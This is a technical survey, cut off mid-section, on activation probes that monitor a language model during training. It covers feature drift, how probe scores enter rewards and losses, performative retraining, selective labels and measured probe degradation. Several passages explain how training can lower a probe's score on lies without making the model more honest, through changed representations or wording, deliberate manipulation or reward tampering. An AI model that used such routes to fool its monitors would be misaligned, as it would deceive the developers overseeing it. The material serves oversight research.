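# Oversight that shifts during training because it reads the trained model's own features

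## How a model's own activations come to decide how it is checked

Developers of large language models check what their models write by having people read samples, using other models to grade them, and running automatic filters for harmful content. A newer kind of check uses the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Some of these numbers vary with properties of the text, such as whether a statement is false or a request is dangerous, and a small classifier can detect that variation. Developers can then use the classifier's output to decide who reviews an answer, whether the answer enters the training data, or how much reward it receives. If the model is still in training, this process is circular, because each training update changes the activations the classifier depends on, and the classifier's output helps determine the next update.

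### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, that holds what the model has computed about it so far. These numbers are the model's activations. Features are activations, or quantities computed from them, that represent some property of the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm.

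A linear probe turns such a vector into a single number:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means "multiply entry by entry, then add". To find w and b, a developer runs labeled texts, such as truthful and deceptive answers, through the model and fits the weights so that the two groups' scores are far apart. The probe flags any text whose score exceeds a threshold. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.6, −0.3, 1) and b = −1, the score is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.0, so a threshold of 0.8 flags the text. The developer must also decide how to combine the many tokens in an answer. Some probes use only the last token, while others average over all tokens or keep the highest score.

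Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little extra compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model generates its activations anyway, so the only added computation is running the probe. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors.

Two rates describe how well a probe works at a given threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and a probe flags 80 of the bad answers and 9 of the 900 good ones. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the probe's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the probe scores a random bad answer above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

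A probe can have a high AUC and still be a mediocre detector. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred had an average AUC above 0.95 on their development data, yet on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but harmless texts can cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured a similar effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They kept a probe and its threshold fixed and replaced the underlying model. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

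### How training moves the model

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, or adapter, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, the adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Even an adapter this small changes the model's activations, because it alters its own layer's output and every later layer then works from the altered input.

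Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Its policy is the rule for choosing on or off at each temperature, and training adjusts this rule so that the thermostat earns more points. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the temperature, and the whole answer corresponds to switching the heater on or off. The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule for producing answers.

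A policy that pursues reward alone tends to exploit errors in whatever computes the reward. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the reference is typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the usual token-by-token estimate: β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the token. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.4 and the reference 0.1 costs about 1.39β.

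*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales. If one answer earns one more point of reward than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The penalty applies only to output probabilities and does not directly limit changes in activations, so a model can in principle represent a text quite differently while giving nearly the same answers.

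Training data also differ in whether the current policy has just produced the answers (on-policy) or they come from elsewhere, such as a fixed collection or an earlier model (off-policy). *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses one method of each kind. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy and learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, one preferred and one rejected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy. It samples several answers to each prompt from the current policy and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. A developer can score a fixed collection once, before training starts, using the starting model's features. On-policy answers do not exist until training is under way, so the developer has to decide which version of the model will supply the features.

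### Once round the loop

Suppose an online shop is training an assistant. A customer asks whether a parcel has left the warehouse, and the assistant says it left yesterday, but the order record shows it did not. The training system reads the assistant's activations on this reply and gets the toy vector from above. The probe's score of 1.0 is above the 0.8 threshold, so the system sends the reply to a careful reviewer, who checks the order record and marks the reply down. A training update then makes such replies less likely.

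The same update also changes the weights that produce the activations. Suppose the same false reply would now give h = (1.6, −1, 0.3). The probe's weights have not changed, and the score is 0.96 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.56. The next time the assistant writes that reply, the system passes it to a hurried reviewer, who likes the confident tone and gives it a good mark without opening the record. The following update makes the reply more likely. An error in the features has now caused an error in the supervision, and training on that supervision has changed the weights that will produce the next features.

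Drift can also push good replies over the threshold, which wastes the careful reviewer's time, and an update can leave the score unchanged. Drift can happen without any pressure on the score, because training on unrelated material also changes activations. If the score influences reward, training may also favour changes that lower the score, whether or not they improve the behaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) implements the whole loop. At every step, the current model writes answers, and probes score its activations on those answers. A LoRA adapter is then updated to lower the scores, while a KL term discourages other changes. In some runs, the researchers then adjust the probes to the changed model before the next step.

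### Four uses of the score

The score can enter training by several routes, and they differ in how directly it reaches the weights.

The shop's system used the probe's score for routing, which means choosing which reviewer or monitor examines an answer. A travel agency could do the same with replies about refunds, sending those that a probe marks as doubtful to a clerk who looks up the fare rules and letting the others through after a glance. Cundy and Gleave study this kind of scheme with a lie detector and two grades of reviewer. The score affects training through the labels that reviewers give, never as a reward. A missed flag does damage only if the cheaper reviewer also gets the answer wrong.

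Filtering uses the score to choose training data. The maker of a homework tutor might score sample replies for flattery and discard the most flattering before training on the rest. In the version Bhalla and colleagues describe, the developer can filter tokens, passages or whole examples, and can reduce their weight instead of deleting them. Filtering creates a loop when the developer trains the model, scores fresh data with the updated model, and trains again. A filter applied only once, before training, creates no loop because it relies on the starting model's features.

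A system can also use a probe's score to choose between automatic monitors. Suppose an office worker asks an assistant for help scanning the company network, which could be maintenance or the start of a break-in. The probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range, so the system has a large, expensive model read the request. Kramár and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues both test such cascades. On a finished model this is ordinary monitoring, and it becomes part of the training loop only if the monitor's verdicts are later used as training data or rewards.

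The most direct method uses a probe's score as the training signal. For example, an assistant that invents a birthplace for a novelist would lose reward in proportion to the probe's estimate that the claim is false. Bhalla and colleagues write the corrected reward in general as r′ = r − λs, where r is the ordinary reward, s is the probe's score for an unwanted property, and λ is the strength of the correction.

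A score can serve as a reward or as a loss. With a reward, the training algorithm receives a number for each answer and makes high-scoring answers more likely. With a loss, it computes how a small change in each of the model's weights would alter w·h + b and adjusts the weights accordingly, so training can change h directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a loss of max(0, 1 + score) for each token, where positive scores indicate the unwanted property, so training stops lowering a token's score once it reaches −1. The model can reach that score by writing something different or by representing the same text differently, and the loss is the same either way.

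### What it means for a check to stay still

Lambert notes that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a static part of the environment, which the designer of the learner cannot alter. For example, nothing a thermostat learns can change what 70°F means. A check is stationary in this sense if it gives the same text the same score at every point in training. The shop's probe was not stationary, because the update changed its score for one false reply from 1.0 to 0.56.

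A conventional grader is a separate model with its own weights. Updating the policy does not change those weights, so the grader stays fixed unless the developer changes it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) describes the same contrast in deployed systems, where guards that read text transfer fairly easily from one model to another, whereas an activation monitor depends on the internal representations of one particular checkpoint (a saved state of a model).

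A fixed reward model can become less accurate as the policy it scores changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines this problem in reward models trained on the starting model's answers. As training makes the policy's answers less like those, the reward model's scores keep rising while human-judged quality stalls or falls. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would help, but Ackermann and colleagues call that computationally infeasible and correct it at intervals instead.

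Training can change which texts the policy produces (text shift) and how the model represents the same text (feature drift). Only text shift affects a separate grader, but both affect a probe on the policy's live activations. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire, a company that wants to steer training with interpretability tools, calls change over time perhaps the hardest problem on its list, since tools that worked at the start of a run can become outdated before the end.

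### Four arrangements

Developers can choose which model supplies the features and whether the probe's weights change during training. In the table, the subscript 0 marks the start of training and t marks the current step.

| Arrangement | Score of a text at step t | What can change the score of an unchanged text |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, frozen probe | w₀·h₀ + b₀ | Nothing |
| Moving features, frozen probe | w₀·hₜ + b₀ | Feature drift |
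| Moving features, refitted probe | wₜ·hₜ + bₜ | Feature drift and refitting |
| Self-score, no separate probe | Computed from the current policy's own probabilities or judgements | Any update that affects them |

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, freeze both the probe and the model it reads. They train a model to retract or correct claims it has invented. To compute the reward, they give the trained model's text to a saved copy of the original model and probe the copy's activations. According to Goodfire's own account of the work, also titled *Features as Rewards*, training signals then cannot flow back through the probe, so the trained model can raise its reward only through the words it produces. The copy has to read every answer, which uses up some of the compute that probing saves, although a run with a KL penalty may already be passing each answer through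 the same reference model. A more basic limitation is that the probe cannot detect anything the trained model computes but leaves out of its answer, because the copy's features represent the text as the original model processes it.

When a developer fits a probe, freezes it, and keeps training the model, the model's features move while the probe stays the same. Duan formally defines the question of whether a probe fitted on one model's activations is still accurate after the model is updated without changing its architecture. Results vary widely. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, while Goodfire found that its reward probes worked equally well on the trained policy, even though they were fitted without that policy's activations.

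Refitting means retraining the probe as the model changes. This is practical because a probe is small, whereas retraining a full reward model is not. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tries two versions. One continues training the probe from its current weights for a set number of steps after each model update, and the other trains it from scratch. Refitting deliberately changes the probe's scores, which is meant to keep the meaning of a high score the same. Both versions reuse the original labelled answers but recompute their activations with the updated model. This addresses feature drift, but it adds no labels for the new kinds of answers that text shift brings.

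A self-score has no w or b to freeze or refit. Bhalla and colleagues mention one form, in which a model can already tell good outputs from bad, and the difference in likelihood it assigns to them provides the reward. Another is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct and use the probability of "yes" as the score. If the current policy does the scoring, the same weights write and grade the answers, so any update may change both the answers and the grading. The developer can instead take the score from a frozen copy, which is then a conventional separate grader.

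## What theory says about a check that changes with the model

When a probe reads the policy's own activations, its score depends on the weights being trained, so an update can raise the reward by changing what the model writes or by changing how the probe scores it. The gradient of the average reward has a separate term for each.

### Two terms in the gradient

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, and R(y) for that answer's reward. The average reward, summed over all possible answers, is

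J = Σ π(y) R(y)

A gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's weights changes. If π and R both depend on the weights, the product rule gives

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R(y)

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so training uses averages over sampled ones. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), the formula becomes

∇J = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R]

where E is the average over answers the policy writes. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give this form for any case in which the same parameters affect both the sampling and the quantity being averaged. The first part, E[R ∇log π], makes well-rewarded answers more likely; call it the text term. The second, E[∇R], changes the weights so that the same answers earn more; call it the scoring term.

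Suppose a model gives a false answer 40% of the time, the probe scores false answers 1 and true ones 0, and the reward is minus the score. The average reward is −0.4. Training can raise it to −0.3 by making the model more honest, so that only 30% of its answers are false, or by lowering the probe's score for false answers to 0.75 while the model gives them just as often.

In ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, the scoring term is zero because the reward depends only on the finished text, as in the usual objective given by Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) in *Controllable AI*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the algorithm uses the reward as a plain number and never differentiates it, so a physical robot or a black-box simulator can supply it. Rewards that depend on the trained parameters have precedents. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) considers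 a controller penalized for the energy its actions use, and derives a gradient with the same two parts.

If the reward is r − λ(w·h + b) and h comes from the current policy, the scoring term is −λ times the average of w·∇h. Training software can leave this term out by stopping the gradient at the score, which treats the score as a constant even though the current model's activations produced it. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), part of the reward depends on the model's current success rate on the question, and the training code stops the gradient at that rate. The resulting update differs from the exact gradient of the objective by a term that depends on how far each correct answer's length score lies from the average.

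Stopping the gradient removes the pressure on the features, but they can still drift as the weights change. With a frozen copy, ∇R really is zero for every text, so the text term is the whole gradient. Prasad and colleagues offer their frozen copy, and constraints that keep the answers natural, as a response to the common worry that a model trained against a monitor will learn to evade it. They found that this defence worked in their experiment, but thought further optimisation could plausibly change that.

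By contrast, a loss on live features, applied to answers the model has already written, supplies the scoring term and omits the text term. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) draws the same distinction for the KL penalty, where putting the estimate in the loss gives one derivative and adding it to the reward gives the other. The choice can matter a lot. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) points out that differentiating the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities directly gives a gradient that averages zero, because probabilities must sum to one. On average, that gradient does nothing to hold the policy near the reference. A probe's score has no similar constraint, so its scoring term can be large.

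| How the score enters training | Text term | Scoring term |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a frozen copy | Used | Zero |
| Reward from live features, gradient stopped | Used | Omitted, though it may not be zero |
| Loss on live features, for answers already written | Omitted | Used |
| Reward and loss together | Used | Used |

Routing is harder to classify because the score matters only when it crosses the threshold. The online shop's false reply gets the same low mark at any score above 0.8, and the mark jumps once the score falls below that. Schulman and colleagues note that differentiating inside the average is invalid for step functions like this one. The slope is zero on either side of the jump, but the average reward still changes as more replies cross the threshold. Routing therefore puts no direct gradient pressure on the features, but drift in the features still changes the labels.

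### Separating new texts from new features

The same division applies to a measured change in a probe's average score:

change = (E_new[w·h_old] − E_old[w·h_old]) + E_new[w·(h_new − h_old)]

E_old and E_new are averages over texts the policy wrote before and after a stretch of training, and h_old and h_new are the earlier and later models' activations on a given text. The first bracket is text shift, measured with the old features. The last part is feature drift, measured on the new texts. The constant b cancels. For a very small update, the two parts correspond to the text term and the scoring term of the gradient.

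Take a probe with w = (1, −0.5) and b = 0, and a model that writes only two kinds of reply:

| Reply | Share before | Share after | h_old | h_new | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 40% | 30% | (2, 1) | (1.4, 1.2) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| True | 60% | 70% | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.2) | 0 | −0.1 |

The mean score starts at 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and ends at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.1) = 0.17. The new replies average 0.45 when scored with the old features, so text shift accounts for 0.15 of the drop and feature drift for the other 0.28. A developer who saw only the mean would think the problem had shrunk by about 70%, although the share of false replies had fallen by only a quarter.

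The size of each part depends on the order of the calculation. If the developer measures drift first, on the old texts, drift is −0.34 and text shift is −0.09. The total doesn't change, but comparisons between runs have to use the same order. The split also counts only activation changes that affect the probe's score. If the activations for a false reply moved from (2, 1) to (2.5, 2), the reply's score would stay at 1.5, although a probe with other weights could give it a very different score.

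To calculate the split, a developer needs a saved checkpoint and one extra pass of the new texts through it. This is easier with a probe that reads the prompt before the model has answered, because the developer can hold the texts fixed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports on such a probe, which was frozen and meant to give positive scores only to problems with a derivable answer. After ten training runs, its average score on underivable problems was also positive, between 2 and 13, although it still mostly ranked derivable problems above underivable ones.

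### Retraining a check on the data it has influenced

A developer who finds drift can refit the probe, but the refitted probe influences further training and changes the data again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when such a cycle stabilizes. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

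Let θ be the predictor's parameters and D(θ) the data that result from using it. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest loss on D(θ), and using the new predictor produces the data for the next round. A predictor is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same predictor.

A predictor that retraining leaves unchanged may not exist. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A review scheme could cycle similarly. If heavy checking stops an assistant from inventing refund rules, the next probe has no examples of invented rules to learn from, so the checking lapses and the assistant starts inventing rules again.

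Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining does converge. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least "earth-moving" needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
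- γ, the strong convexity, is a minimum for how steeply the loss curves upward in every direction.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two predictors by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable predictor from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, three rounds reduce a distance of 8 to 1 or less. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never converges because one of the three conditions fails, and a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeats that convergence is not guaranteed unless all three hold.

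Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, but swapping two hidden units in a network, together with their connections, gives different weights with identical outputs and therefore the same loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some cases where the loss is not convex in the weights, assuming instead that the data respond in a limited way to the model's predictions. The paper notes that many applications would need a further step, because people and systems often respond to decisions based on the predictions. Routing is an example, since an answer's label is not affected until the score crosses the threshold.

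A linear probe meets the theorem's conditions more easily than the network it reads. Fitting one by logistic regression with a quadratic penalty on its weights w is a strongly convex problem, and it is smooth as long as the activations are bounded. The sensitivity condition is harder to establish, because D(w) here consists of the activations and labels from training a large network under probe w, and the theorem gives no way to bound how much they change when w does. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same predictor always produces the same data. But a policy's weights depend on its earlier training, so the same probe would read a different policy at step 100 than at step 1,000.

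A stronger penalty on w raises γ and so makes the condition easier to meet, but it may make the probe less accurate. Another option is to reuse data from earlier rounds. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that this makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. For a probe, that would mean refitting on activations from several checkpoints, some of which may represent the same property differently.

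Convergence does not guarantee a good result. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the predictor's score shifts the odds of the coin flip it predicts. With a bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable parameter is 0.25, while the parameter with the lowest error on its own data is 0.33. They prove that the two are close when ε is small and the loss is suitably well behaved, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which stable predictors are arbitrarily bad. For oversight, even the predictor with the lowest error could be a poor outcome, because a probe can be perfectly accurate about a policy that lies all the time.

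In this account, the predictor is retrained. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the policy change its own reward and its environment's behaviour, which is closer to training under a live probe. They show that repeatedly optimising a regularised objective leads to a stable policy under assumptions about the environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a policy found this way is generally not the best one available.

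### When changing the check pays

Convergence results don't depend on why the data change. There is separate research on when a learner gains by changing the data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender can improve its click predictions by learning what readers like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

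An incentive is present, in their terms, if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning method would not find that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction is zero for each, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the variation in the other at the next step, which makes later predictions easier. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because each update depends only on the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners trained this way often failed the test, because the outer process compares later performance and so favours learners that have made their own task easier.

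Stopped gradients hide an incentive in a similar way, because the gradient leaves out how each update changes the probe's scoring of a text. But if a developer trains ten models with different settings and keeps the one with the lowest average probe score, that choice can bring back the pressure that the stopped gradient removed, because the score includes any drop caused by changes in the features. Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simple tests but failed in their simulated recommender.

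In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent that maximises reward has a reason to interfere with how the reward is calculated. It has a reason only if it can cause some event that increases the reward it observes. They draw the possible causes as a diagram and look for paths from the agent's actions to the reward. If no path passes through the reward's inputs, the agent has no reason to influence them, but if one does, the agent may have a reason.

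Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area and can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. A possible remedy is to compute the reward from what the agent believes, since an agent that knows about the pictures would not believe the diamonds are there. The weakness they describe is that such a reward depends on how the agent encodes its beliefs. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. They note that further training or tampering could change a model's encoding in this way. A probe-based reward has the same weakness because it also depends on the model's internal state.

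Updating the reward function whenever the encoding changes would fix this, and refitting a probe is an attempt to do so. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present encoding will last. Under their assumptions, it has no reason to influence later encodings, though it could still seek out beliefs that the reward function misreads. These arguments concern agents that plan ahead to maximise reward, and whether training a particular language model produces such an agent has to be tested empirically.

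### Lies that never get a trusted label

The convergence theorem assumes that the developer sees the true outcome for every case. Routing breaks this assumption because only flagged answers get a careful review. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, which arises because doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill. Machine learning researchers usually call it selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical work to 1983 and the machine-learning version to 2017.

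Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 150 of them lies, and a probe catches 90% of the lies with a 1% false positive rate. It flags 135 lies and about 8 honest answers, 143 in all. Later the model tells 200 lies in 1,000 answers, and the probe catches only 67.5% of them. It again flags 135 lies and 8 honest answers. The careful reviewers get the same number of answers both times, and about 94% of those are lies, so they can't tell from their reviews that the number of missed lies has risen from 15 to 65.

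A random audit of the unflagged answers would distinguish the two cases. If reviewers carefully check 200 of the roughly 857, they should find about 3.5 lies in the first case and 15 in the second. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large. A sample of 20 would be much less useful because it would contain no lies about 70% of the time in the first case and about 20% of the time in the second. The larger audit also lets the developer estimate the true positive rate. Fifteen lies in 200 imply about 64 among all the unflagged answers, so the probe is catching about 135 of 199 lies, or 68%.

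Refitting the probe on the flagged answers alone would not fix it. It could learn to tell the 8 false alarms from the 135 lies it caught, but it would have no examples of the 65 lies it missed. Labeling every unflagged answer honest would be worse, because those 65 lies would be mislabeled in the training set and would train the probe to keep missing them.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) that the resulting error can be as large as the range of allowed parameters permits. Their counterexample can be restated for a lie detector. Every answer is a lie. A feature x equals −1 in 90% of the answers and 1 in the rest, and the detector's score is θx, where θ can be anywhere from 0 to some maximum B. Fitting the detector on all the answers would set θ to 0, because any positive value makes the larger group look honest. But a detector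 with a positive θ flags only the answers with x = 1. All of those turn out to be lies, so retraining on them pushes θ up to B. The detector then has the highest confidence that B allows while missing 90% of the lies, even if the model's behaviour never changes.

The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample gives more weight to the kinds of case that rarely appear in it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here, even when no hidden factors influenced the selection. With a fixed threshold, they fail because an answer below it has no chance of getting a trusted label, and no weight can make up for a case that never appears. A random audit gives every answer some chance of getting one. In the example above, each audited answer would stand for about 4.3 unflagged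 ones when the developer refits the probe.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy for cases that stay unlabelled. The developer sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a positive label for each kind of case, then trains against the worst possibility they allow. For a linear classifier, they show that this update differs from the one with full labels by at most a constant times the average gap between the limits, with labelled cases counted as zero. If 857 of 1,000 answers are unlabelled and the developer knows nothing about them, the average gap is 0.857. Narrowing the gap to 0.1 for each unlabelled answer would reduce the average to 0.086. In a simulated lending system, the method closely matched retraining with complete labels. However, the limits have to hold for every kind of answer, and an audit that establishes the overall rate of missed lies may provide little information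 about a rare type.

### Three routes to a misleading score

If an audit finds that lies score lower than they used to, there are three possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

Drift can occur as a side effect of training, unrelated to the score. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing the incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, so it may still occur incidentally.

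Another mechanism is selection. A policy samples several false answers, and the probe happens to miss one because of its wording. That answer gets a higher reward and becomes more common. This involves no plan, and it also works against a frozen copy. When the score is a loss on live features, training can favour changes in representation, again without a plan.

To manipulate the check deliberately, the model would also have to represent that something is checking it and act in order to change the result.

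A matched training run helps show whether the probe's scores for lies fell because training used them or as a side effect of training in general. The developer repeats the training with the same prompts and number of steps, but takes the rewards from a source that does not use the probe, and records the probe's scores without acting on them. If the scores for lies fall as much in this run, using them did not cause the fall. If they fall much less, using them probably did, provided the difference holds across several repeats.

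Researchers can then trace selection by applying the text-and-feature split only to answers that careful reviewers have confirmed as lies. If the new lies score lower than the old ones even with the old features, the wording or content has changed in a way the probe misses. If the new lies still score high with the old features but not with the new ones, the representation has changed. A loss on live features should cause more of this change in representation than a reward from a frozen copy, which puts no pressure on the representation.

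Neither comparison can identify manipulation, since a model trying to lower its score might change its wording, its features or both. A more direct test keeps the weights fixed and changes only what the model is told about the check. A habit left over from selection should appear whether or not the prompt mentions a probe. If mentioning a probe lowers the scores of lies but not of true answers, that is evidence of manipulation. The evidence would be weak if the training prompts had mentioned probes, because selection could then have produced a habit that depends on the mention. Testing with a check that the model had never trained against or been told about before would largely remove that explanation. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have an incentive to manipulate the check but lack the ability.

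## Measurements of how probes lose accuracy when a model is updated

Whether an update ruins a probe depends on the kind of update and on what the probe detects. Duan tested both factors by fitting probes on two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updating the models without refitting the probes.

### Twelve updates and four kinds of probe

Duan's four probes are linear and read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. One detects harmful requests, and another detects personal information. The refusal probe was trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, such as "killing" a Python process and "killing" a person. The fourth probe detects high-stakes situations and uses synthetic examples.

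Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Six use LoRA adapters. Duan trained one adapter for general instruction following, one for safety and one for removing personal information from text, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The last is QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, in this case for safety. Duan repeated the tests at six layers, with five versions of each probe. Some quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 comparisons of one probe before and after one update.

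Every probe started with an AUC of at least 0.75. Duan counted a loss of 0.05 or more as a big drop and called a probe unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70. Quantization caused big drops in 1.9% of cells and made no probe unusable. LoRA caused big drops in 43% of cells, whether or not the adapter was merged, and QLoRA caused them in 54%. About 14% of probes became unusable in each of the three fine-tuned groups (merged LoRA, unmerged LoRA and QLoRA). The QLoRA figure covers only the safety adapter, while the LoRA figure averages over three adapters, so differences in training data may explain part of the gap.

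The results also varied widely between the four kinds of probe:

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% | 4% |
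| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% | 0% |

These averages include quantization, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantization accounts for only 16 big drops across all four probes, so at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuned cells for personal information (82%) had a big drop, and 43% of them ended up unusable.

The high-stakes row also contains a loss that AUC does not reflect. The share of high-stakes cases that the typical probe caught fell by 12 percentage points even with the false positive rate held at 1%, which requires the developer to reset the threshold after the update.

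Duan suggests that fine-tuning may displace a narrow property, such as personal information, more easily than a broad one, such as harmfulness. Training the adapter for removing personal information also exposed the model to the same kind of text that the personal-information probe reads. But the refusal probe stayed fairly stable under the safety adapter, so training on a behaviour does not always spoil the probe for it.

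Most of these probes read prompts, but a training system that checks responses needs probes that read responses. In a smaller test of 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. The main results may therefore understate how much accuracy probes would lose in such a system.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Rechecking every probe after every update takes labelled data and time. Duan therefore trained a model to predict how much AUC a probe would lose from information available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes in activation space. Duan compared this model with simple lookup tables, which predict the average loss seen in similar cells.

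When Duan held out a whole family of updates, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual accuracy losses, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The best lookup table had a correlation of 0.58. For a model absent from the training data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a gap smaller than the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance. A developer with a new model therefore has less reason to trust the predictions.

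Duan's ranking can help a developer decide which cells to recheck first, but it cannot show that an unchecked probe still works. A developer who could recheck only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large accuracy drops by using the ranking than by using simpler selection methods.

### Signals that move and signals that disappear

A probe can fail after an update because the model no longer represents the property or because it represents it differently. Fitting a new probe on the updated model distinguishes these cases, because the new probe would also fail if the information were gone. In the 42 cells where Duan tried this, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the models still represented the property, but in a way the old probes no longer read correctly.

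Refitting needs labelled examples. Duan also tested a cheaper repair, realignment, which needs only unlabelled text:

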